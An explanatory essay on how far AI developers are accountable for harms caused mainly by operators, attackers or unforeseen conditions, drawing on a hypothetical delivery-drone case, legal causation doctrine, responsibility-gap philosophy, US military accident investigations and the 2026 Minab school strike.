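# Can AI developers be held accountable for failures caused mainly by operators, adversaries and unexpected conditions?

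## The question and the argument for excusing developers

When an AI system injures someone, its developer is usually one of several parties involved. Another company may have deployed the system, one of that company's employees may have been supervising it, and an outsider may have tampered with it. People disagree about how much the developer must answer for, especially when an operator's mistake, an attack or unexpected conditions caused most of the harm. Armed forces have investigated such failures in weapons and ships for decades, and courts have long dealt with injuries that have more than one cause.

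There is still little case law on AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English private law applies to harm from AI. The statement is not legally binding, but the lawyers in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to influence the courts. In the United States, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a basic disagreement over whether companies should pay for any harm their AI agents cause, or only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable precautions.

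### The parties and a running example

The developer is the organisation that designs, trains or builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, a delivery company or an army. The operator is the person running or supervising the system when it fails. The victim is whoever gets hurt, often a bystander who had no say in how the system was built or used.

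"Developer" can refer to several parties. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the participants the Taskforce recognised in an AI supply chain, including data providers, firms that build general-purpose "foundation" models, firms that turn those models into applications, and companies that host them. Any responsibility must fall on people and organisations, not on the AI system itself. The system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe legal duties, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) denies that it is a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

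Delivery drones are a convenient example because the roles are easy to see. Walmart customers now order eggs, ground beef and phone chargers by drone, and separate companies such as Zipline and Alphabet's Wing fly the drones, Fortune (2026) reports. An Amazon drone struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026, broke apart and fell to the ground, according to *Prime Air Drone Falls in Residential Area During Texas Test Operations* (2026), a notice from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating* reports that two more Amazon drones hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona.

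Suppose, then, that a developer sells a drone to a delivery company, and that one of the company's employees watches its flights from a control room. One afternoon the drone falls on a pedestrian and injures her. The story has three versions:

- **The operator case.** The manual gives a maximum wind speed. The operator launches the drone in a stronger wind, and it loses control.
- **The attack case.** Somebody transmits false positioning signals, a trick known as spoofing. The drone miscalculates where it is and flies into a wall.
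- **The glare case.** Low sun bounces off a glass building at an unusual angle and blinds the camera. The drone clips a cable it would normally have avoided.

In each version, the failure has an outside cause, meaning something other than the developer's own choices. That cause is an operator's error in one version, a third party's deliberate act in another, and the surroundings in the last.

Real accidents rarely have such clear-cut causes. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical accident in which a drone landing at a suburban house hits a child who has run towards it. One possible explanation combines several causes: the light and wind were acceptable when the operator checked them but got worse on the way, the drone could not diagnose its own problems, and the operator did not call off the flight. Other possible explanations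 include badly labelled training data and an attacker who jams or spoofs the sensors. The parties who might have to pay include the manufacturer, the suppliers of individual AI components, the delivery company and the attacker.

### What counts as causing harm

Courts normally start with cause in fact, which they usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a given act or omission. In the operator case, the pedestrian would have walked home unhurt if the operator had kept the drone on the ground, so the launch passes the test. But many other factors pass too, including the pedestrian's bus being on time, since the drone would have hit empty pavement if the bus had been late. The developer's omission also passes, because the drone would never have left the depot if the developer had fitted a lock that prevents take-off in high wind.

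So an event can have many causes in fact, and Porter and colleagues stress the difference between *a* cause and *the* cause. On their account, an actor is causally responsible if it was one of the causes, whether or not it was the most important.

They also favour a more careful test than "but for", which fails when more than one factor would have been enough to cause the result. If the false signals and the glare struck at the same moment, and either alone would have brought the drone down, then removing just one of them would not have prevented the crash. The "but for" test therefore counts neither as a cause, which is absurd. Under the alternative, the NESS condition, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The signals belong to one such set and the glare to another, so both are causes.

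English courts have another way around the problem when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant may then need to show only that a party "materially contributed" to the damage, and that the Taskforce saw no reason in principle not to apply this approach to AI.

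The "but for" test requires a court to work out what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that this can be hard to establish when a system is opaque. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give an example in which the defendant might show that the same drone would have broken off its landing safely in an almost identical scene with slightly different weather.

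Cause in fact includes even the bus running on time, so courts apply a second test, proximate cause. An act is a proximate cause of harm if it is connected to the harm closely enough for the law to assign responsibility. American courts most often ask whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. Anyone who launches a drone in a gale can foresee that it might fall on someone. A later event that nobody could foresee may end an earlier party's responsibility, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause.

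The term "proximate cause" is a little misleading, because it refers largely to a judgement about how far responsibility should reach. In 2010 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential restatements of American law, proposed calling it "scope of liability" instead. Even the underlying concept takes some work to identify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* assembles sixteen facts about Anglo-American liability as data from which to extract it.

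### Liability, blame and accountability

Causing harm does not by itself make anyone liable, meaning legally obliged to pay for the harm or otherwise remedy it. The most common basis for liability is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take against foreseeable harm. Porter and colleagues divide it into four conditions: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. If the drone's developer never tested the camera against low sun, although any competent rival would have, that looks like a breach. If the developer tested thoroughly and this particular glare still came as a surprise, a negligence claim would be much harder to win.

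Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that it rests on the idea that a person who uses a dangerous object for her own purposes should also bear the loss when it causes harm. Product liability falls between strict liability and liability for carelessness. The victim need not show that the producer was careless, but must show that the product was defective, for instance because of a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. Whittaker notes that English law currently applies its strict product rules to AI only where the AI is part of something tangible, so they could cover the drone but probably not a chatbot.

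Strict liability may also just postpone the argument about fault. If the delivery company has to pay the pedestrian whether or not anyone was careless, it will very likely claim against the firms that supplied the drone or its AI components, and fault or defect will matter again in that claim.

Moral responsibility and blame are both separate from liability. For Porter and colleagues, an actor is morally responsible for an outcome if it caused the outcome voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is to blame only if it also failed to meet the standard of care and respect owed to other people. A firm under strict liability, for example, may pay for an accident that was not its fault. A developer that ignores warnings about a cracking rotor deserves blame even if, by luck, no drone ever hits anyone and it owes no compensation.

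Accountability means being obliged to explain one's conduct and to face consequences for it. It is wider than liability because the consequences can include a fine, a grounding order or a lost contract as well as damages, and because the duty to explain can arise before anyone wins a lawsuit. For example, regulators opened investigations in the same week as the crane collision in Arizona. Investigators often try hard to keep explanation separate from blame. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has advised its patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame and liability.

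### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for excusing the developer is short:

- **Premise 1.** A developer answers only for harm caused by its own faulty choices.
- **Premise 2.** In these failures the main cause was an operator, an adversary or the conditions.
- **Premise 3.** Where the main cause lies elsewhere, no faulty choice of the developer caused the harm.
- **Conclusion.** The developer is not accountable.

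The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Under premise 2, the outside cause is only the *main* one, so there may be lesser causes, and the argument needs premise 3 to exclude them. The conclusion is about accountability, so it follows only if premise 1 covers explaining, investigating and putting things right as well as paying compensation. Someone could reject this argument but accept a more modest one that replaces "accountable" with "liable".

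Parts of the argument already appear in policy. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. This proposal is narrower than the argument above because it covers neither glare nor an operator's honest mistake. Even so, Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, finds that it leaves unresolved where product design ends and responsibility for harm caused by users begins.

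Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems fair. The Taskforce used the example of a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Freshfields reports that an AI developer may similarly escape liability for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. To many people, it also seems unfair to make the developer pay in the operator case, where the operator ignored the wind limit that the developer had printed.

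In the glare case, the argument for excusing developers rests more on the limits of foresight. Developers of machine-learning systems fit a model to data instead of writing complete instructions for every situation, so they are less sure of what it will do. A vision system that performs well on familiar images can fail to recognise objects in new lighting, and no test programme will include every reflection from every building. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, connects this uncertainty with the "responsibility gap", the difficulty of holding developers responsible for what their systems do. It also warns that a human operator can then take the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand.

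Liability could also keep useful products from people who would benefit from them. A developer that had to pay every time someone overloaded, jammed or dazzled one of its drones might raise its prices or leave the market. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely, under current law, to impose strict liability on its makers. Plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In its proposals on protecting children, the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

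Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Premise 1, that developers are accountable only for their own faulty choices, is partly a legal claim, and strict liability is the obvious test of it. It is also partly a moral claim, so philosophers' work on control and foresight is relevant. Duties to warn, monitor and repair are relevant too, since a developer might owe them whether or not it did anything wrong.

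Military accident investigations are the most useful records for assessing premise 2, that the main cause was external, because officials had to decide which of a failure's causes to put first. Research on operator error helps check their choices, because what looks like an operator's own mistake may result from the design of the controls.

Premise 3 is that if the main cause lies elsewhere, no faulty choice by the developer is among the causes. Whether that is true depends on how courts handle harm with several causes: accidents that someone else started but a product's design made worse, crimes that a company could have made harder to commit, and injuries for which judges divide the fault. Technical research on attacks and unfamiliar conditions shows what a developer could have anticipated. The Taskforce gave great weight to foreseeability. It doubted that developers would often be liable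 for misuse by bad actors, but thought it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. If the drone in the glare case was flying itself, the developer's liability in an English court could depend on whether anyone should have expected a camera to meet such glare.

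## Control and foresight as conditions of moral responsibility

The claim that a developer answers only for its own faulty choices draws on an old idea in moral philosophy. Most philosophers accept that someone deserves praise or blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If somebody shoved John into the button, he lacked control. If he pressed it freely but took it for a light switch, he lacked knowledge. Either way, it seems wrong to blame him for the broken arm.

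Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight has to be. Some think he is responsible only if he believed that Mary might break her arm, or something very similar. Others think he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. Many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when it is a person's own fault. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill, most philosophers would blame him anyway.

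An outside cause seems to rule out both control and foresight on the developer's part. When the delivery drone falls on the pedestrian, the developer's staff may be asleep on another continent. In the operator case, the operator decided to launch, and in the attack case, the attacker chose the time and place. In the glare case, nobody chose to cause the failure, and perhaps nobody had ever seen such a reflection.

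A further complication is that the developer is an organisation. Kate Devitt, in a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, mentions the objection that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt or shame. She still treats military organisations as morally responsible, and points out that people blame organisations for harm that their decisions make possible. Anyone who denies that organisations can be morally responsible would have to blame individual managers and engineers instead.

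### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that learning machines defeat both conditions comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker specifies how it will behave and the operator relies on that. The operator answers for the results while the machine keeps to the specification, and the maker answers when it does not.
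3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour during use, in response to surroundings that the maker does not control.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it does on a particular occasion.
5. So for some of its actions, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For the later steps, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and its designer has to permit them.

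The argument is a weaker defence of developers than it looks. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly advertise the dangers. In another footnote, he argues that statistical predictions of the lift's behaviour do not help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance does not rule out a particular error. On the less demanding view of foresight, however, statistical knowledge could be enough. A developer who knows that a few drones in every hundred will misjudge a cable can foresee that some of them will hit something, even if it cannot say which.

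The third step also isn't true of every AI system. If the drone's software doesn't change after delivery, the drone does not learn in flight. Matthias would still consider it hard to predict, because he thought people could find out what a neural network had learned only by testing its behaviour. That difficulty is a reason for the developer, who controls the testing, to test the drone thoroughly.

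Sparrow (2007) made a related argument in *Killer Robots*. The paper imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and considers who should be tried for the war crime. Sparrow argued that blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent. If the manufacturer disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on the responsibility. The more decisions the machine makes for itself, the less responsible its programmers are, like parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer accepts a risk, as she does when firing artillery that may miss, but blaming her also becomes unfair once the weapon is autonomous enough to choose its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

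Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, tries to close the responsibility gap by arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. That may work within an army, but a private developer is usually outside the chain of command.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Developers therefore cannot easily use his argument to show that they are innocent. If it is wrong to field a machine because nobody could answer for what it does, then people who knowingly build it for the battlefield seem to be already at fault for building it.

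### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have very little control when he crashes, but people blame him because he had control when he started drinking and knew he would drive home. Philosophers call this tracing. Tracing also explains why John's ignorance is no excuse if he threw away the booklet.

For a developer, the earlier choice is often the decision to release a system. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias treated unpredictability as an excuse, but in this example it is grounds for blame because the manager knew about it. The paper adds that this reasoning is more controversial for technology developers, who have less power over managerial decisions. That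 caveat matters less when "developer" means the whole company, including its managers.

Philosophers such as Michael Zimmerman, who apply the knowledge condition strictly, object to tracing. If blame always requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware at the time that doing so was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he wasn't, we have to look for a still earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may not be one. By the same reasoning, engineers who never thought about low sun would be blameless, however obvious the problem was to everyone else.

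Many philosophers think that blaming people only for risks they were consciously aware of excuses too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a babysitter who forgets a child's dietary restrictions and feeds her something she is allergic to. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though the allergy was not on her mind. Such a rule would also let people protect themselves from blame by not thinking about the risks. This second point applies especially well to companies, which have a good deal of control over what they will know because they decide how much testing to pay for.

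Still, tracing can justify blaming the developer only if the earlier choice was faulty. Some writers say that gaps in blame are neither new nor especially troubling. A bridge can collapse although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that we would first need to know which precautions are reasonable for AI, and that this is the hard question. They do not want engineers alone to decide it, and note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion. But if the developer tested the drone's cameras in low sun, in many cities, to a standard that outsiders would also accept, there may be no earlier fault.

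### Many hands and shared errors

Sometimes someone is at fault, but outsiders struggle to find out who. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applied them to machine learning.

The barrier Nissenbaum called "many hands" arises because many people contribute to a system. One team may collect the drone's training images, another may choose the model, and a different company may have built the pre-trained network that both teams rely on. Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. For instance, a developer who expects a skin-cancer classifier to be 94% accurate can dismiss individual misdiagnoses as part of the expected 6%. If accuracy drops after release, the developer can call that a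 bug too, even when negligence caused it. People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Finally, software companies can keep ownership of their products while denying responsibility for them in the terms of service.

None of these barriers shows that the developer lacked control. Cooper and colleagues grant that some errors are more plausibly inherent in machine learning than they were in older software, but the standard for what is unavoidable shifts over time. Once better tools exist for catching an error, failing to catch it starts to look sloppy. They also think that tracing harm through reused components is a solvable technical problem. Holding the organisation accountable reduces the problem further, since the injured pedestrian does not need to find out which engineer picked the images, though she may still need to find out which company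 did.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that investigators can neatly separate human errors from machine errors. She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argued that war already produces many accidents for which nobody is criminally responsible, so autonomous weapons systems (AWS) are a concern only if they widen that gap. Bo answers that comparing humans with AWS is misconceived, because armies use AI in systems of sensors, algorithms and people that influence one another. She cites press reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If the target was a civilian, the software, the officer and whoever arranged for him to work at that speed all contributed to the error.

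Bo also uses the idea of a "forced error", a person's genuine mistake that earlier features of the system made inevitable. In some aviation cases, control had moved to automated systems but the pilot still took the blame, becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Bo's account is useful mainly because it treats control as something that several parties can have at different times. The developer in the operator case did not control the launch, but it controlled the cockpit display, the warnings and whether the drone would take off in a gale. Bo leaves open much of the harder question of how much blame each party deserves. Her subject is criminal responsibility for war crimes, and she knew of no war crimes prosecutions involving such systems. She also warns that responsibility spread over so many people could in effect disappear.

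### Two developers and one attacker

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell identical drones. Both know that false positioning signals can mislead a drone, but leave out a cheap check that would catch them because adding it would delay the launch. An attacker happens to send false signals to one of Alder's drones, which flies into a wall and injures someone below. Birch's drones fly for years without being attacked.

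Most people would be angrier with Alder, although everything within the two companies' control was the same. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. If blame depends on control, Alder and Birch deserve equal blame. Zimmerman accepts this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he denies that the consequences of an act, even foreseen ones, make a person more blameworthy. This view is hard to follow in practice, since people routinely condemn a reckless driver who kills a child more severely than an equally reckless one who gets home safely.

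The example gives a reason not to excuse Alder, whichever side is right about luck. Birch was careless whether or not an attack followed. Alder made the same choice for the same reason, so it was careless too, and an attack months later could not change that. The attack may still affect whether Alder's carelessness counts as a cause of the injury, or whether Alder has to pay for it.

If both companies had fitted the check and tested it well, but the attacker had used a method that nobody could reasonably have expected, neither company would be to blame, even though a person below Alder's drone was injured. Tracing gives sensible answers in both this version and the careless one because it is based on the choices the companies made. Bo's approach begins with errors, so in the careless version it would lead investigators to Alder's missing check but might never lead them to Birch's.

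### Which forms of accountability need control

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps that AI can open or widen. First, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Second, people may be unable to explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot say why an AI system reached a diagnosis. Third, public bodies may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens. Fourth, the people who build or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a no-fault compensation scheme might pay the victims of drone crashes but draw attention away from preventing more crashes.

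They propose addressing the gaps together through "meaningful human control", an approach that covers institutions and training as well as software. It requires, among other things, that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands both its limits and her own responsibility for it.

Their distinctions also help with premise 1, that a developer answers only for harm caused by its own faulty choices. The premise is most plausible when applied to blame. On the usual view, Alder is to blame only if it controlled the decision to omit the check and could have foreseen the danger, though it need not have controlled the attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes "attributionists" who dispute the need for control. They think blame can be appropriate without it if what a person does reflects her judgements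 or moral character.

Explaining requires much less. Cooper and colleagues point out that the accountable party may be someone who can explain the harm but is not directly responsible for it. Alder can describe its tests and its reasons for the design even if the attack was unforeseeable. It can also explain why it thought the drone's vision system was ready to sell, though it may be unable to explain every output of that system.

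Correcting a fault requires control only over what happens next. After the unforeseeable attack, both companies know that the method exists. Birch has harmed nobody, yet it now has the same reason as Alder to change its drones or at least warn its customers. If it does nothing and one of its drones crashes in the same way, it cannot claim that it did not know about the risk.

Compensation need not depend on control. Matthias observes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, societies often spread the cost through taxes and insurance. The law can also make the developer pay through strict liability. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person could volunteer to take responsibility for an autonomous machine's future actions in exchange for a prestigious office, despite having no other causal link to those actions. A company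 could make a similar promise in exchange for permission to fly. Alder's lack of control over the attack therefore does not settle who should pay. If Alder does not pay, the cost will fall on the deployer, an insurer, the public or the injured person, who had no control over the attack either.

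## How military investigations decide what caused an accident

Premise 2 of the argument for excusing developers is that the main cause of the failure was an operator, an adversary or the conditions. Which cause someone identifies as the main one depends partly on what they are trying to achieve. The US armed forces illustrate this because they normally hold two inquiries into the same serious aircraft crash.

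### Two inquiries into one crash

A safety investigation aims to prevent future crashes. In the Air Force, a senior officer leads a small board that typically includes a pilot, a maintenance officer, a flight surgeon and a specialist in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and working conditions affect what they do. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, so a pilot can admit that he misread a gauge without fear that his commander will use the admission to discipline him. The promise can also cover contractors who help the board investigate equipment they designed or built. The services treat these statements and the board's own analysis as privileged and do not release them to the public.

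The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force captain was severely injured when he ejected from an aircraft, and he sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The companies wanted the confidential witness statements for their defence, but the Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

A separate accident investigation, often called the legal investigation, produces the report that families and journalists can read. Its board also has a senior officer as president, and a military lawyer advises it. For the most serious crashes, federal law requires most of the voting members to come from outside the unit that had the accident. The safety board hands over factual material such as flight data but withholds confidential witness statements, so the legal investigators have to interview the witnesses again, without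 promising confidentiality. The Army and Navy have comparable administrative inquiries, which they also use for shootings, bombings and collisions at sea.

This arrangement is a problem for anyone who wants developers to explain themselves publicly, because a developer may give its frankest account of a design to the safety board, which keeps it private. The public relies on other investigators, who may never have heard that account. The services argue that developers might not speak frankly at all without a promise of confidentiality, and that the safety of crews still flying the same model may depend on what developers disclose.

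### Causes and contributing factors

Air Force safety investigators count as a cause any act, omission, condition or circumstance whose correction would probably have prevented the accident or reduced the damage. This is close to the "but for" test, but emphasizes what somebody could fix. In the operator case, the launch and the missing wind lock are both causes, and the definition doesn't make either one the main cause. Army safety investigators also record hazards that were "present but not contributing", such as a misleading battery display that played no part in the crash.

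Legal investigators come closer to naming a main cause. Under section 2254 of title 10 of the US Code, they must give an opinion on the cause or causes of an aircraft accident if the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, they must describe any factors they think substantially contributed. An Air Force board president now needs only a preponderance of the evidence to give an opinion on the cause, meaning the opinion is more likely than not to be right. Army investigators apply a similar standard.

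The Air Force used to require "clear and convincing" evidence before the president of an investigation board could call something a cause, but only a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard, for a contributing factor. The difference mattered after an F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska in November 2010, killing its pilot, Captain Jeffrey Haney. A malfunction had cut off his normal oxygen supply, and to start the emergency supply he had to pull a ring beside his seat. The board president found by clear and convincing evidence that the cause was Haney's failure to recognise that he was diving and to recover in time, and listed the aircraft's controls and switches only as contributing factors. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the facts in the report did not support the board president's opinion to the required standard, but the Air Force stood by that opinion.

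Under rules like those, investigators could list a design problem as a contributing factor because it was harder to prove than other causes, even if it mattered just as much. The term "contributing factor" can also describe a serious failure. Army investigators used it for a contractor's poor supervision of the employee who carried out the 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan.

### From the operator's act back to the organisation

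The Defense Department gives its investigators a method for finding causes beyond the operator's actions. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which draws on the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents in organisations, sorts findings into four levels. Investigators start with the act, which may be a slip, a poor decision or a deliberate violation. They then look for preconditions, such as fatigue, bad visibility or confusing instruments. The next level is supervision, and the highest is the organisation, including its budgets, training policies and equipment purchases.

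In the operator case, the act is the decision to launch above the wind limit. Perhaps the operator's screen showed the wind at ground level, where it was calmer. Her supervisor may have praised colleagues for flying on days when the wind was close to the limit, and the delivery company may have bought a cheaper model without an automatic lock. An investigator who stops at the act will correctly report operator error but miss these other possible causes.

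Even the full method has no level for the developer. Investigators can record a bad display as a precondition, or an unwise purchase as an organisational failure, but they follow the chain of command upwards from the operator, and the company that designed the display isn't in it. The board's membership also directs attention to the crew, because pilots, mechanics and doctors know how a careful crew behaves but are less likely to know why a procurement office accepted a particular interface ten years earlier. Changes to the crew's procedures are also quicker to make, since a commander can change a checklist much faster than a contractor can redesign a cockpit.

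Boards do find faults in equipment, especially physical faults, because a laboratory can examine a cracked turbine blade. They more easily clear software that met its specification. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* traces accidents such as the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner back to software development. It criticises inquiries that blame the crew because the software "performed flawlessly". Such a finding may be accurate even if the specification was poor.

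### Keeping the investigators' opinion out of court

Section 2254(d), which dates from 1992, bars courts from considering the legal investigators' opinion on what caused or contributed to an aircraft accident as evidence in any civil or criminal case arising from it. Nor can anyone treat that opinion as an admission of liability. Lawyers can still try to use the facts in the report under the ordinary rules of evidence.

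The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* shows how such an opinion can affect a trial. A Navy training aircraft had crashed in Alabama, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, arguing that a defect in the fuel control had caused a loss of engine power. The Navy's investigator wrote that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened, but he thought pilot error was the most probable cause and accepted that a loss of power remained possible. The trial judge let the jury see most of this, and the jury found for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that courts could admit investigators' opinions that were based on a factual investigation and seemed trustworthy, but it ordered a new trial for a different reason.

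Supporters of the barrier can point out that the investigator is not a judge and that the families had no chance to question witnesses during the inquiry. Jurors may defer to an officer's conclusion without examining how he reached it. Investigators might also soften their opinions if they knew millions of dollars depended on the wording. Congress has imposed a similar rule for civilian crashes, barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in suits for damages.

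The argument against the barrier is that a military board often has the best access to the wreckage, the data and the crew. A bereaved family may not be able to afford experts to repeat the work. Judges could also assess opinions one at a time, as *Rainey* allowed, excluding the unreliable ones and admitting the rest.

The rule that keeps investigators' conclusions out of evidence deprives the manufacturer of helpful evidence if they blamed the pilot, and the family if they blamed the design. If boards tend to concentrate on operators, the rule may help people who sue developers more often than it hurts them. Even when the official finding is pilot error, the court has to decide on other evidence whether the design was defective.

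### The strike on the school in Minab

Section 2254 covers aircraft accidents, but not missiles that fly where their users sent them, as the missiles seem to have done in the deadliest recent case involving military AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

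The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them, and the school gained its own entrances and a painted sports field. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there reportedly used the data to create coordinates without checking that it was current. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that US doctrine requires targeting officers to review current intelligence rather than simply accept an inherited label.

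Later reporting described earlier mistakes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

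Commanders also had a more direct warning. The Pentagon's target-development platform showed alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, as retold in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Staff updated the records of missile launchers and aircraft first, and many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began.

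AI's contribution is less clear. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, can suggest and rank targets, and includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts and said the base had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Officials speaking about the preliminary inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

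By October the reported explanation had changed. According to Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, citing their unpublished final report. Both accounts could be true, since people may have entered the wrong label years ago and others may later have trusted software to catch such mistakes. "Overreliance" sounds like a fault of the user, but an investigator using the Defense Department's own classification would also ask what encouraged it, including whether the software showed users how old a label was.

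The official findings are still hard to check. Pentagon advisers told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported the plan. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* says that a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them. Nobody had ordered the full review of imagery and other intelligence that the DIA almost always conducts after a notable strike. One official defended this, saying the inquiry needed to be independent of agencies with a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable because the DIA had supplied the label, but another of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together.

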